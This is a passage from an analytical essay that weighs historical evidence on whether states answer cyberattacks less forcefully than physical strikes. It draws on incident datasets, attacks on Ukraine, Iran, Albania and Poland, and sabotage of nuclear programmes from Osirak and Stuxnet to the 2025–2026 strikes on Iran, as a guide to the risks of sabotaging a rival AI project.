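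A better test would give one team an AI project and let another team attack it, using a cyberattack in half of the runs and missiles in the other half. The damage and the evidence about the attacker would be the same in both versions. The victim's team would then choose a response, and the attacker's team would face the consequences. If 30 per cent of victims used force after the cyberattack and 60 per cent did after the missiles, researchers would need about 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

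## How have states responded to real cyberattacks?

States have carried out hundreds of known cyber operations against each other since 2000. Most drew no visible response, and victims that did respond usually chose hacking, sanctions, criminal charges or diplomatic expulsions. Healey (2022), in *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After*, wrote that no state had yet answered a rival's cyberattack with a physical one, and later cyberattacks on Albania and Poland drew no physical response either. This is good evidence that a modest cyberattack is unlikely to start a war, but much weaker evidence about one big enough to stop a project that a rival government prizes, because states have rarely tried anything on that scale.

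### Counting the replies

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness maintain the best-known record, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which covers cyber operations between pairs of rival states. *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) explains the criteria for including an operation. A government must have launched or approved it, and the target must be a government body or a private organisation of national importance, such as a power company, a defence contractor or a major news outlet. At least two verifiable sources must support the attribution, and the researchers wait a year before coding an incident in case the evidence changes.

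In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen examined 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. About a third drew a cyber response from the victim within a year. The researchers scored the severity of attacks and responses on a ten-point scale, and their figures can be grouped as follows.

| Severity of the attack | Attacks | No cyber response | Equal or milder response | More severe response |
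|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 104 | 66 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 101 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| 4–6 | 67 | 39 | 27 | 1 |
| All | 272 | 184 | 58 | 30 |

Valeriano and Jensen write that a response rarely increases the severity. Only 11 per cent of all attacks drew a more severe response, but these made up about a third of the responses. Nearly all of them followed minor incidents, and only one of the 67 most serious attacks drew a more severe response. The figures may also overstate how harsh a typical response was, because they record the victim's most severe cyber response in the following year. When rivals hack each other constantly, it is hard to tell a response from the next operation. Most of the more serious responses were American counterattacks on the networks of Russian and Chinese hackers.

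Victims responded to 49 per cent of sabotage operations (17 of the 35 meant to damage or degrade a target), compared with 28 per cent of espionage operations. The 49 per cent figure is a better estimate of the risk of a response to sabotage than the average for all operations, which is lower because espionage makes up more than half of the dataset.

These figures cover only cyber responses. A victim that imposed sanctions or bombed the attacker would appear in the "no cyber response" column, so the table does not show how often victims retaliated with force. In their 2018 book, Valeriano, Jensen and Maness looked beyond cyber responses and found that cyber operations between rivals were not associated with escalation to crisis or war.

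The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* introduced version 2.0 of the dataset in 2022. This version covers 433 incidents up to 2020, of which 61 per cent are espionage and about 11 per cent are attempts to degrade a target. No incident scores above six for severity. Scores from seven to ten represent sustained national damage and deaths, so the dataset contains no examples of the attacks most likely to bring an armed response.

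The number of incidents depends heavily on the rules for including them. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from EuRepoC, a European project with a wider scope, lists 3,416 for 2000 to 2024. Valeriano and Maness prefer strict rules because wrongly blaming a state has serious consequences. But strict rules also exclude attacks whose sponsor stayed in doubt, and the outcomes of those attacks would matter to a saboteur hoping to avoid retaliation.

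### Hacking and shelling in Ukraine

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested whether cyberattacks affect violence from day to day. They collected records of 1,841 cyberattacks by the two sides in the conflict in eastern Ukraine between August 2013 and February 2016, along with 26,289 violent events in the Donbas region, and kept only events that more than one source had reported. Their statistical model predicted each side's daily cyberattacks and violence from both sides' cyberattacks and violence on previous days, to see whether a sudden rise in one was followed by a change in another.

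Each side responded to the other's physical attacks with more of its own. Government violence rose after rebel violence and peaked about two days later, while the rebels responded to government attacks at once. Cyberattacks had no such effect. After 30 days, earlier government operations explained 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence, and rebel operations explained 7 per cent of the variation in government violence, while cyberattacks explained at most 2 per cent. The two sides' hackers did not respond to each other either. Kostyuk and Zhukov found similar patterns in Syria.

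This is the most direct comparison of cyber and physical attacks in the historical record, because the same enemies used both in the same months. But the damage was very unequal. The physical attacks killed people, while the most common cyberattacks flooded websites with traffic, and hacking security cameras was also common. The results therefore fit the effects-based view as well as they fit a firebreak. The model was also built to detect responses within days, so it could miss retaliation that came six months after a single serious intrusion.

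*Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022), by Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke, makes a similar argument about the full-scale war, that cyber and conventional conflict do not directly cause each other.

### Attacks on power, fuel and industry

Attacks on important infrastructure are closer to what a saboteur of an AI project would attempt. None of the attacks in the table is known to have directly killed anyone.

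| Attack | Damage | Who blamed whom, and when | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Ukraine blamed Russia within days; the US charged Russian officers in 2020 | Restored power by hand; it was already fighting Russian-backed forces |
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Ukraine blamed Russia within two months; the 2020 US charges also covered this attack | Restored power; no separate military response known |
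| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malware wiped computers in Ukraine and worldwide, at a cost of about $10 billion | Ukraine blamed Russia within days; the US and Britain did so in February 2018 | The US imposed sanctions and later brought charges |
| Iranian fuel stations, October 2021 and December 2023 | Payment systems failed at most of the country's stations | An Iranian official blamed Israel and the US within days of the first attack | Restored service; no military response known |
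| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems stopped working in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | The EU, the US and Britain blamed Russia in May 2022 | Ukraine was already resisting the invasion; other governments condemned the attack |
| Iranian steel plants, June 2022 | Production stopped at one plant; the hackers' video appeared to show a fire and spilled molten steel | A group called Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility; many analysts suspect Israel | The company denied structural damage; no military response known |
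| Albanian government systems, July 2022 | Public services went offline and the attackers destroyed data | Albania blamed Iran in September 2022 | Cut diplomatic relations |
| Volt Typhoon intrusions in the US, made public in May 2023 | No known disruption | The US and its allies blamed China in May 2023 | Issued warnings and removed malware from hundreds of routers |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator; power and heat kept flowing | Poland blamed hackers linked to Russia in January 2026 | Published its findings; no military response known |

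Four of these attacks hit Ukraine while it was already at war, so they are weak evidence of whether a cyberattack would lead a country at peace to start a war. Ukrainian forces were firing at Russian-backed troops before the 2015 blackout and kept firing afterwards. The Viasat attack, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, is better evidence of how other countries respond, because it also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Germany and its allies condemned the attack, although they were imposing severe sanctions over the invasion anyway. The Carnegie Endowment calls it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack weakened communications among Ukrainian front-line troops. If it did, it was the most militarily useful attack in the table, though outsiders could barely see that effect.

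Attacks on Ukraine's grid also allow a rough comparison between cyberattacks and physical strikes. The two cyberattacks caused blackouts of a few hours. From October 2022, Russia attacked the grid with missiles and drones, leaving millions of people without power, and Ukraine went on to strike refineries and power facilities inside Russia. Ukraine responded far more harshly to the physical strikes, but those strikes also did far more damage, and the war had become much bigger by then. The comparison is between typical attacks, so it doesn't show how Ukraine would have responded to malware that destroyed as many transformers as the missiles did.

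NotPetya is the best evidence that governments can tolerate great economic damage. The losses were on the scale that made Leal and Musgrave's survey respondents want retaliation, yet the American and British governments did not use force. Two features of the attack may have contributed to their restraint. The losses were spread across many companies in many countries, so no government lost anything it regarded as vital. They also took eight months to name Russia as the attacker, and most companies had recovered by then. An attack that concentrated $10 billion of damage on a single national project would have neither feature.

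Albania's response was the strongest by a government at peace. According to the Modern War Institute, Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 before expelling Iran's diplomats instead. Within days, hackers hit the Albanian police's border control system. American agencies described the attack as probable retaliation for Albania blaming Iran and cutting ties. The exchange therefore continued after Albania's peaceful response, but it stayed non-violent. Albania's restraint was partly due to its limited capability, since it could hardly have bombed Iran by itself.

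Most of the other victims were also weaker than the state they suspected. Iran had reason to fear a war with Israel and the United States, and Poland would not lightly attack a nuclear-armed neighbour. The United States is the exception, but China's intrusions had not damaged anything when American officials made them public. Emily Harding told Congress that the hackers had entered water, power and port systems on the mainland and in Guam, and that China could use this access to disrupt life around the bases from which American troops would deploy to a Pacific war. She also described an Iranian attack on American water plants in November 2023, and complained that both events received little attention because they were cyberattacks. Her account of the American reaction is reasonable, but intrusions that never shut anything down are weak evidence of how Washington would respond to losing a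 major facility.

The Polish case shows how little outsiders may know even about a well-studied attack. The targets included more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, linked the hackers to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had pointed with moderate confidence to a different group. In August, CERT Polska (2026) revealed that the attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant that December. They got in through a private mobile network, a route investigators had not seen before. The public learned of this part of the attack about eight months after it happened, when any pressure for a quick response had passed.

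### The building in Gaza

People who doubt that cyberattacks are safe often cite an Israeli air strike in May 2019. The Israeli military announced that it had stopped an attempted Hamas cyberattack and then bombed the building in Gaza where the hackers worked. News reports described this as the first time a military had immediately answered a cyberattack with force.

The strike shows that no absolute rule protects hackers from bombs. It also counts against the strict effects-based view, because the cyberattack had failed and caused no damage. But it is a weak example of escalation, because Palestinian groups fired hundreds of rockets into Israel that weekend and Israeli aircraft were already hitting targets all over Gaza. By RAND's definition, bombing one more building escalated the conflict only if one of the parties believed that the nature of the conflict had changed.

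Hamas is also not a state, so the case need not contradict Healey's claim about rival states. Israel did not have to fear that Hamas would respond to an air strike by invading or launching nuclear missiles. A state at peace with a rival state would be much more cautious about answering a cyberattack with an air strike. The Israeli strike is more relevant to sabotage during a war, when a state may treat hackers and their offices like any other military target.

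### The strike that Trump called off

The usual example on the other side is the cyberattack that President Trump approved in June 2019 after calling off air strikes on Iran. According to press reports, it disabled systems that controlled missile launches and a database that Iran used to track ships in the Gulf. Healey writes that Iran's supreme leader "blocked any large, direct retaliation" and that Iran limited its response to cyberspace.

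On this reading, the cyberattack worked as the pressure release that Healey and Jervis describe. Valeriano and Jensen give another example in their Cato Institute paper. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of attacks flooded the websites of Turkish banks and government offices with traffic. Valeriano and Jensen point out that this was better than Russian missiles hitting Turkish bases.

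Both examples depend on what would have happened otherwise. Without a cyber option, Trump might have ordered the air strike, or he might have relied on the new sanctions that he also imposed. He would have objected to the estimated 150 deaths either way. The cyberattack had reportedly been in preparation for weeks, so it may not have replaced the air strike. Nobody has shown that Russia would have bombed Turkey if it had been unable to hack Turkish banks, and Russia could also have used economic sanctions.

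Iran's calm also has several possible explanations. Iranian leaders had just watched an American president step back from an attack, and the cyberattack caused little damage that the Iranian public could see. The calm did not last. In December 2019 a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani a few days later, and Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq, injuring more than a hundred American troops. The cyberattack did not cause these events, but it delayed escalation by six months at most.

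The case supports the narrow claim that a state that is determined to act, and would otherwise bomb, runs less risk by briefly disabling computers than by killing 150 people. Because this compares a mild cyberattack with a deadly air strike, it cannot separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of the deaths.

### Attacks that never happened

States tend to launch only the cyberattacks they expect the victim to tolerate, so the record makes cyberattacks look less likely to escalate than they would be in general.

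The record of past cyberattacks can understate the risk of severe ones if governments avoid launching attacks they expect to be dangerous. Suppose governments consider 100 cyberattacks. Eighty are mild, each with a 1 per cent chance of bringing an armed response, and 20 are severe, each with a 40 per cent chance. If governments launched all 100, they could expect about nine armed responses. If they recognise the danger and launch only the 80 mild ones, they can expect fewer than one. A researcher who studied the results would correctly report that about 1 per cent of the attacks led to an armed response, but a leader who relied on that figure to order a severe attack would underestimate the risk by a factor of 40.

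The real proportions are unknown, but there is good evidence that governments select in this way. In 2012 President Obama issued a secret directive that required officials to vet offensive cyber operations. Valeriano and Jensen write that it was meant to keep the effects non-lethal and limited in size, which they call a clear attempt to avoid escalation. President Trump later loosened the rules, but he also worried. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, he told an adviser who was preparing cyber options against China and other powers that they were "going to get me in a war". A War on the Rocks review of the escalation literature lists deterrence and tacit bargaining among the reasons states have kept their operations below a certain level.

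The record contains too few severe attacks to show how likely they are to provoke an armed response. In the Cato Institute figures, only 15 attacks scored five or six for severity, and if Healey is right, none of them led to one. But even if each attack had carried an 18 per cent chance of an armed response, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none across all 15. The data therefore cannot rule out a risk that high for attacks at that level, and they include no attacks that were more severe.

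Selection also affects the evidence on physical strikes. A government that bombs another country is often already at war or has decided that it can accept one, so some of the escalation that follows air strikes comes from the situations in which states use them. This probably exaggerates the gap between cyberattacks and physical strikes. When states bomb only rivals too weak to hit back, the bias runs in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

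### Hidden attacks and hidden replies

Datasets also miss whatever governments manage to keep secret. Valeriano and Maness accept that much cyber activity starts out hidden, but they say leaks and security companies' reports eventually expose it. They believe the activity that becomes public is a representative sample.

The public record may not be representative. A victim that wants to avoid a confrontation has a motive to say nothing, as Carson's theory of collusion predicts, so the hidden cases probably include many with very mild responses. If so, the public record makes cyberattacks look more dangerous than they are. But governments can hide their responses too. If a government answered secret sabotage with an unexplained explosion at a factory, researchers who knew about the explosion but not the sabotage would not connect the two. The datasets also leave out failed attempts that the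 victim never noticed, which is sensible for a study of responses but makes it harder to see what attackers were willing to try.

### No crisis between equals

Pessimists worry most about cyber operations during a military crisis between two nuclear-armed states of similar strength, which had not happened when Fischerkeller published *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* in 2021. Buchanan and Cunningham likewise noted in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both built offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. India and Pakistan did fight for four days in May 2025, and hackers on both sides joined in, but their attacks were minor compared with the missiles and air strikes.

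Fischerkeller mainly objects to using evidence from rivalries to predict behaviour in crises. Rivals often have disputes, but most never become crises. In one widely used dataset of military disputes, only 23 per cent included a crisis. None of the cyber disputes that Valeriano, Jensen and Maness studied met the usual definition of a crisis. Their finding that cyber operations do not lead to crises may be correct, but it does not show that such operations are harmless once a crisis has begun.

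He adds that some features that make a cyberattack tolerable in quiet times, such as reversibility, may be drawbacks in a crisis. An attacker may think that switching off a system temporarily is a gentle signal, but the victim cannot know that the attacker intends to restore the system, and may feel that it has to act before things get worse.

The war in Ukraine has been the most serious test so far. In March 2022, Healey thought Russia might answer Western sanctions with cyberattacks on banks or gas terminals, and that NATO governments might hack Russian military networks to protect civilians. He put the chance of a cyber conflict growing into a war between Russia and NATO at less than 10 per cent. Nearly four years later, hackers linked to Russia tried to cut off heat to Polish homes in midwinter, and Poland, a NATO member, did not respond with force. This is some evidence that states can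 show restraint even during severe hostility. But the heating stayed on, so the Polish government never had to decide how to respond to a successful cyberattack.

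## Did sabotaging nuclear programmes by code provoke less than bombing them?

States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes with both malware and bombs, so these attacks are the closest historical comparison for a preventive attack on an AI project. No cyberattack on a nuclear programme is known to have provoked armed retaliation, whereas Iran answered the air campaigns of 2025 and 2026 with missiles. But neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007, and Iran responded to a 2020 explosion at its main enrichment plant about as quietly as it had to malware there. The scale and deadliness of an attack, and the victim's fear of a wider war, explain these responses better than whether the attacker used code or explosives.

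### What Stuxnet did

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, tubes that spin fast enough to separate out the isotope used in reactors and, at higher concentrations, in bombs. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), which draws largely on journalists' accounts, reports that President George W. Bush disliked both of the obvious ways to stop it. He could support an Israeli air strike or continue talks that might fail and might not reassure Israel. Bush told his staff he needed a third option, and US Strategic Command suggested a cyber operation. The United States and Israel then spent years building and testing Stuxnet.

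The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the malware had to arrive on a removable drive. An early version was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in one section of the plant. That could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

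A later version attacked the devices that set the speed of the centrifuges' motors. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, describe the cycle. For 15 minutes the malware pushed the motors from their normal 1,064 hertz towards 1,410, close to the speed at which the aluminium rotors would fly apart. It then waited about 27 days, slowed the motors for 50 minutes, and waited another 27 days before repeating the cycle. It also switched off the warnings to the operators, who were watching recordings of normal readings.

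The designers wanted Iran to blame itself. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) quotes a participant who said the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". For a while this worked. Iran fired scientists and shut down large blocks of centrifuges without finding the cause.

Outsiders know roughly how much damage Stuxnet did because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly counted Iran's centrifuges. From those counts, Albright and colleagues infer that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. By the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 cascades containing 1,804 centrifuges, though not all of them had necessarily broken. Up to 10 per cent of centrifuges of this type failed each year anyway, or about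 220 in three months at a plant this size, so the losses were well above normal. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation, since a batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed together.

Estimates of the delay vary much more. An article from INSS, an Israeli security institute, concludes from IAEA figures that Stuxnet gained its creators several months at most, but it also mentions officials' forecasts that implied a delay of several years. Lewis (2020), writing in a journal for former intelligence officers, repeats a claim that the delay was a year and a half to two years.

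Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose during the quarter in which the centrifuges broke. A Cato Institute article adds that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's judgement that Stuxnet caused "only a temporary slow-down" at best. The rising output shows that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but output might have risen faster without the malware. Albright and colleagues note that the plant was producing far less than its designers intended.

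### How Iran responded

A Belarusian security company announced on 12 July 2010 that it had discovered the malware, roughly two and a half years after the early version became active. Iran did not know of any sabotage before then, so its calm during that period is not evidence that it would tolerate sabotage.

Iranian leaders played the attack down. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the atomic energy agency, said in November 2010 that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". These statements fit Carson's theory that victims help keep covert attacks quiet when they want to avoid a confrontation. But the leaders may also have been embarrassed, or wanted to hide from their enemies how well the weapon had worked.

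Iran continued to expand enrichment and built up its own hacking forces. In 2012, malware called Shamoon destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and in 2012 and 2013 floods of traffic disrupted American banks' websites. Many analysts blame Iran for both and treat them as revenge for Stuxnet, but the link to Stuxnet is uncertain. Shamoon came two years after Stuxnet was discovered and only months after similar malware hit Iran's oil ministry. Aanonsen notes that some analysts see the bank attacks as a response to Stuxnet and others as a response to American sanctions.

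Iranian hackers also attacked the casino company owned by Sheldon Adelson after he publicly called for the United States to bomb Iran. So Iran was using cyberattacks at the time to respond to several kinds of provocation, not only to cyberattacks on itself.

If Shamoon and the bank attacks were retaliation, Iran escalated by widening the conflict to Saudi Arabia and to private companies that had nothing to do with Stuxnet. But it did not use force, and this is the best single piece of evidence that a state can suffer physical damage to its most valued strategic project without going to war, as long as code causes the damage and nobody dies.

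Lindsay's 2013 article *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* gives a reason to doubt that Iran held back only because the attack used code. He argues that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is already working. The United States chose sabotage partly because it wanted to avoid a war with Iran, and Iran had at least as much reason to fear a war with the United States, which had troops in neighbouring Iraq and Afghanistan. On this view, fear of a wider war restrained both sides, and it might have restrained Iran after a small physical attack too.

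### Two bombed reactors

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to an article republished by FlaglerLive. Israel announced the raid. Iraq complained to the UN Security Council, which condemned Israel, but Iraq did not retaliate with force. It was already fighting a major war with Iran, whose aircraft had attacked the site the year before, and it shared no border with Israel.

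Iraq did not respond with force to an open and deadly air strike on a prized nuclear project, so Iran's restraint after Stuxnet does not prove that cyberattacks are safer than bombing. The two cases better support the conclusion that a victim with few good military options often does nothing after either kind of attack.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to show that Iraq responded to the raid by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme. Until then, Iraq's interest in a bomb had been "directionless and disorganized", according to her study, as quoted in an article from USC Dornsife. Osirak was a way to gain expertise, not to produce plutonium for weapons, so the raid removed less of a threat than Israel believed. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi*, said the later secret effort involved 5,000 people.

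The Osirak raid forced Iraq's scientists to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the programme was very inefficient. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme. Iraq might have wanted a bomb anyway because of its war with Iran, so the raid may not have been the only cause. Still, a government that counted only military retaliation would judge the raid a success and miss its most dangerous consequence, Iraq's push for a bomb.

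Israel's second attack of this kind went better. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, and Syria did not retaliate or rebuild. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, because its leaders thought a public boast would push President Bashar al-Assad into a war to save face. Syria helped by saying that the target was an unused military building, and then cleared the site.

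The raid shows that the mutual secrecy Carson describes can also follow a bombing. American officials published photographs and other evidence of the reactor in April 2008, seven months after the raid, and Syria still did not respond with force. By then much of the pressure for an immediate reply had presumably passed. But Syria was also much weaker than Israel, so it might have held back even if Israel had announced the raid the next morning.

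In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack on a nuclear programme depends on how advanced the programme is. She argues that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may struggle to find another supplier. A state that can already make its own nuclear fuel has the skills to rebuild and influential people who want to, so an attack may speed up its programme. The results in between are mixed. Syria is an example of a state with little infrastructure, although the civil war that began in 2011 also gave Assad more urgent problems. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer named Iran as a country where an attack could hasten a bomb.

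### Explosions at Natanz

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. News reports attributed it to a bomb planted by Israel. Iranian officials first said they knew the cause but would not reveal it for security reasons, and they did not call it sabotage until August. Iran is not known to have responded with an armed attack. It announced that it would build a replacement hall inside a nearby mountain.

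This explosion and Stuxnet are the two most closely matched cases on record. Both damaged centrifuge work at the same plant, neither is known to have killed anyone, and no one acknowledged sponsoring either. Iran avoided open conflict both times, although Stuxnet used code and the later attack apparently used explosives. The match is imperfect because the damage was unequal and the attacks were ten years apart. Iran had also exchanged strikes with the United States in January 2020 and may have been especially keen to avoid further fighting. Still, the two cases don't support the idea that a state will tolerate a cyberattack but not a bombing.

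Iran avoided a direct military response even after its leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was shot dead outside Tehran in November 2020. Iranian leaders blamed Israel for the killing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran responded by further increasing enrichment. Its parliament also passed a law that reduced inspectors' access.

In April 2021, Natanz suddenly lost power. Zetter explains in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that this was probably more than minor sabotage, because centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and if the main and backup power fail together, vibration can tear them apart. Accounts of the method still differ. Some early reports described a cyberattack, and Aanonsen includes the incident in a table of destructive cyber operations, but later reports described explosives.

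Iran blamed Israel for the blackout almost immediately, before establishing whether code or explosives had done the damage. Within days it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet and a short technical step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons. An explosion damaged an Israeli-owned cargo ship off the United Arab Emirates that week. Israeli officials suspected Iran, but the two countries had been attacking each other's shipping for months, so the explosion may not have been a response to the blackout.

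Iran's nuclear response was quicker and more dangerous in 2021 than after Stuxnet. One reason may be that Iran was then negotiating over a return to the 2015 nuclear deal, and enriching uranium to a higher level gave it something to trade. Another may be that Iran had learned to expect sabotage.

Vićić and colleagues use a mathematical model of a government deciding whether to continue a project that brings sanctions or other drawbacks. The government continues if it thinks the project is likely enough to succeed. If it doesn't suspect sabotage, it mistakes the damage for its own incompetence and may give up. But the more it expects sabotage, the more it blames failures on an enemy instead of its engineers, and the less each failure discourages it. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing from sabotage but has to keep doing it, because the project would look more promising if the failures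 stopped.

Stuxnet could discourage Iran only until Iran discovered it. The sabotage of 2020 and 2021 could still destroy equipment, but it could no longer make Iranian leaders doubt their own scientists in the same way. It also gave those leaders a reason to retaliate, which they had lacked when they thought the centrifuges were failing on their own.

### The June 2025 strikes and the 2026 war

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing nuclear sites, missile bases and air defences across Iran, and killed senior commanders and scientists. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran responded the next day by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that houses American forces. It reportedly warned Qatar and the United States first, and nobody was hurt, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on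 Iran*. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

Iran thus responded to bombing in two very different ways within a fortnight. Israel's campaign killed many people and threatened Iran's leadership and defences, and Iran attacked Israeli cities. The American raid hit only nuclear sites and killed nobody, as far as is known, and Iran's reply was close to symbolic. Deaths alone may not explain the difference, because by then Iran had used up or lost many of its missiles, and it had more to fear from the United States than from Israel. But the American raid does show that a physical attack on nuclear sites can draw a limited reply even in the middle of a war.

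American agencies disagreed about how much time the strikes had gained. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at months, while John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said new intelligence showed much more severe damage. The bombing clearly achieved more than Stuxnet by one measure, the length of the disruption. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Stuxnet never stopped enrichment for close to sixteen months.

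But the time Iran needs to make a weapon also depends on the uranium it already has, and inspectors can no longer check that. The IAEA's last figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes, and the speaker of its parliament promised that the nuclear programme would "move forward at a faster pace", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

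This is a serious disadvantage of bombing compared with Stuxnet, after which inspectors stayed in Natanz and could count the broken centrifuges. Braut-Hegghammer had warned that attacks can drive a programme underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security. Her other warning, that Iran would speed up its programme, remains unproven. The lack of visible repairs suggests that Iran has not done so, but outsiders would struggle to see the work if it had moved underground.

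The strikes of June 2025 also failed to settle the dispute. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, in an operation they called "pre-emptive", and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the United States had been in talks with Iran that month. President Trump said a main reason for the war was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although he had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the programme.

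Iran retaliated far more widely this time, attacking targets in several Gulf states, including data centres, and closing the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and on 17 June signed a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed within two weeks, according to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026).

The war shows how far a preventive campaign can spread. But it is a poor measure of how states respond to an attack on a strategic project, because the first wave killed the head of state and left Iran fighting for the survival of its government, not just for its centrifuges. The extra violence also gained little time. In May 2026, US intelligence estimated that Iran could make a weapon in less than a year, the same estimate it had given after the June 2025 strikes (Al-Monitor, 2026).

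### What separates the quiet cases from the violent ones

| Attack | Means | Deaths | Openness | Delay | Immediate reply | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Air strike | 11 | Israel announced it | Disputed | No armed reply | A larger secret effort by a slower route |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Air strike | None confirmed | Israel silent until 2018 | Lasting | No armed reply | Syria did not rebuild |
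| Stuxnet, about 2007 to 2010 | Malware | None known | Hidden until July 2010 | A few months to two years | None while hidden; possible cyberattacks from 2012 | Enrichment kept growing |
| Natanz, July 2020 | Explosion, reportedly a planted bomb | None known | Visible, but nobody claimed it | Unclear | No armed reply known | Work moved underground |
| Natanz, April 2021 | Blackout caused by code or explosives | None known | Visible, but not officially acknowledged | Unclear | Possibly an attack on a ship | Enrichment to 60 per cent |
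| Iran, June 2025 | Air campaign | More than 1,000 in Iran, by its government's count | Open | Months to years | Missiles at Israel and a US base | No visible repairs; inspectors shut out of bombed sites |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Air campaign | Thousands | Open | Little change in the time needed for a weapon | Attacks on Israel and Gulf states; Hormuz closed | Bombed sites still closed to inspectors |

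The table covers only seven attacks on three countries, five of them on Iran, so it cannot support a statistical conclusion. It does show that physical attacks do not always start wars, since Osirak, al-Kibar and the 2020 explosion did not. Osirak also shows that an attack can be public and deadly without provoking a military response.

Both attacks that clearly led to missile retaliation were broad campaigns that killed many people and hit far more than nuclear sites. That pattern fits the effects-based view at least as well as it fits a firebreak between code and explosives. It may also reflect differences in the ability to retaliate. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had few good ways to hurt Israel, while Iran in 2025 had a large missile force. But Iran already had missiles that could reach Israel when it learned of Stuxnet, so being able to retaliate was not enough by itself to make it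 do so.

Selection affects these cases, as it does the wider record of cyberattacks. Attacks on nuclear sites are rare, and the Belfer Center brief points out that states have considered them much more often than they have carried them out. Israel bombed single reactors in countries it expected not to retaliate. Iran and Iraq, more evenly matched, bombed each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, but they were already at war. Israel's two unanswered air strikes may therefore make bombing look safer than it would be against an equally strong rival in peacetime. Stuxnet may be misleading in the same way, because its makers were also much stronger than Iran.

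Malware's one real advantage was that for years Iran mistook its effects for bad engineering. Malware that wrecked a plant overnight would lose most of that advantage.

### Substitute or prelude?

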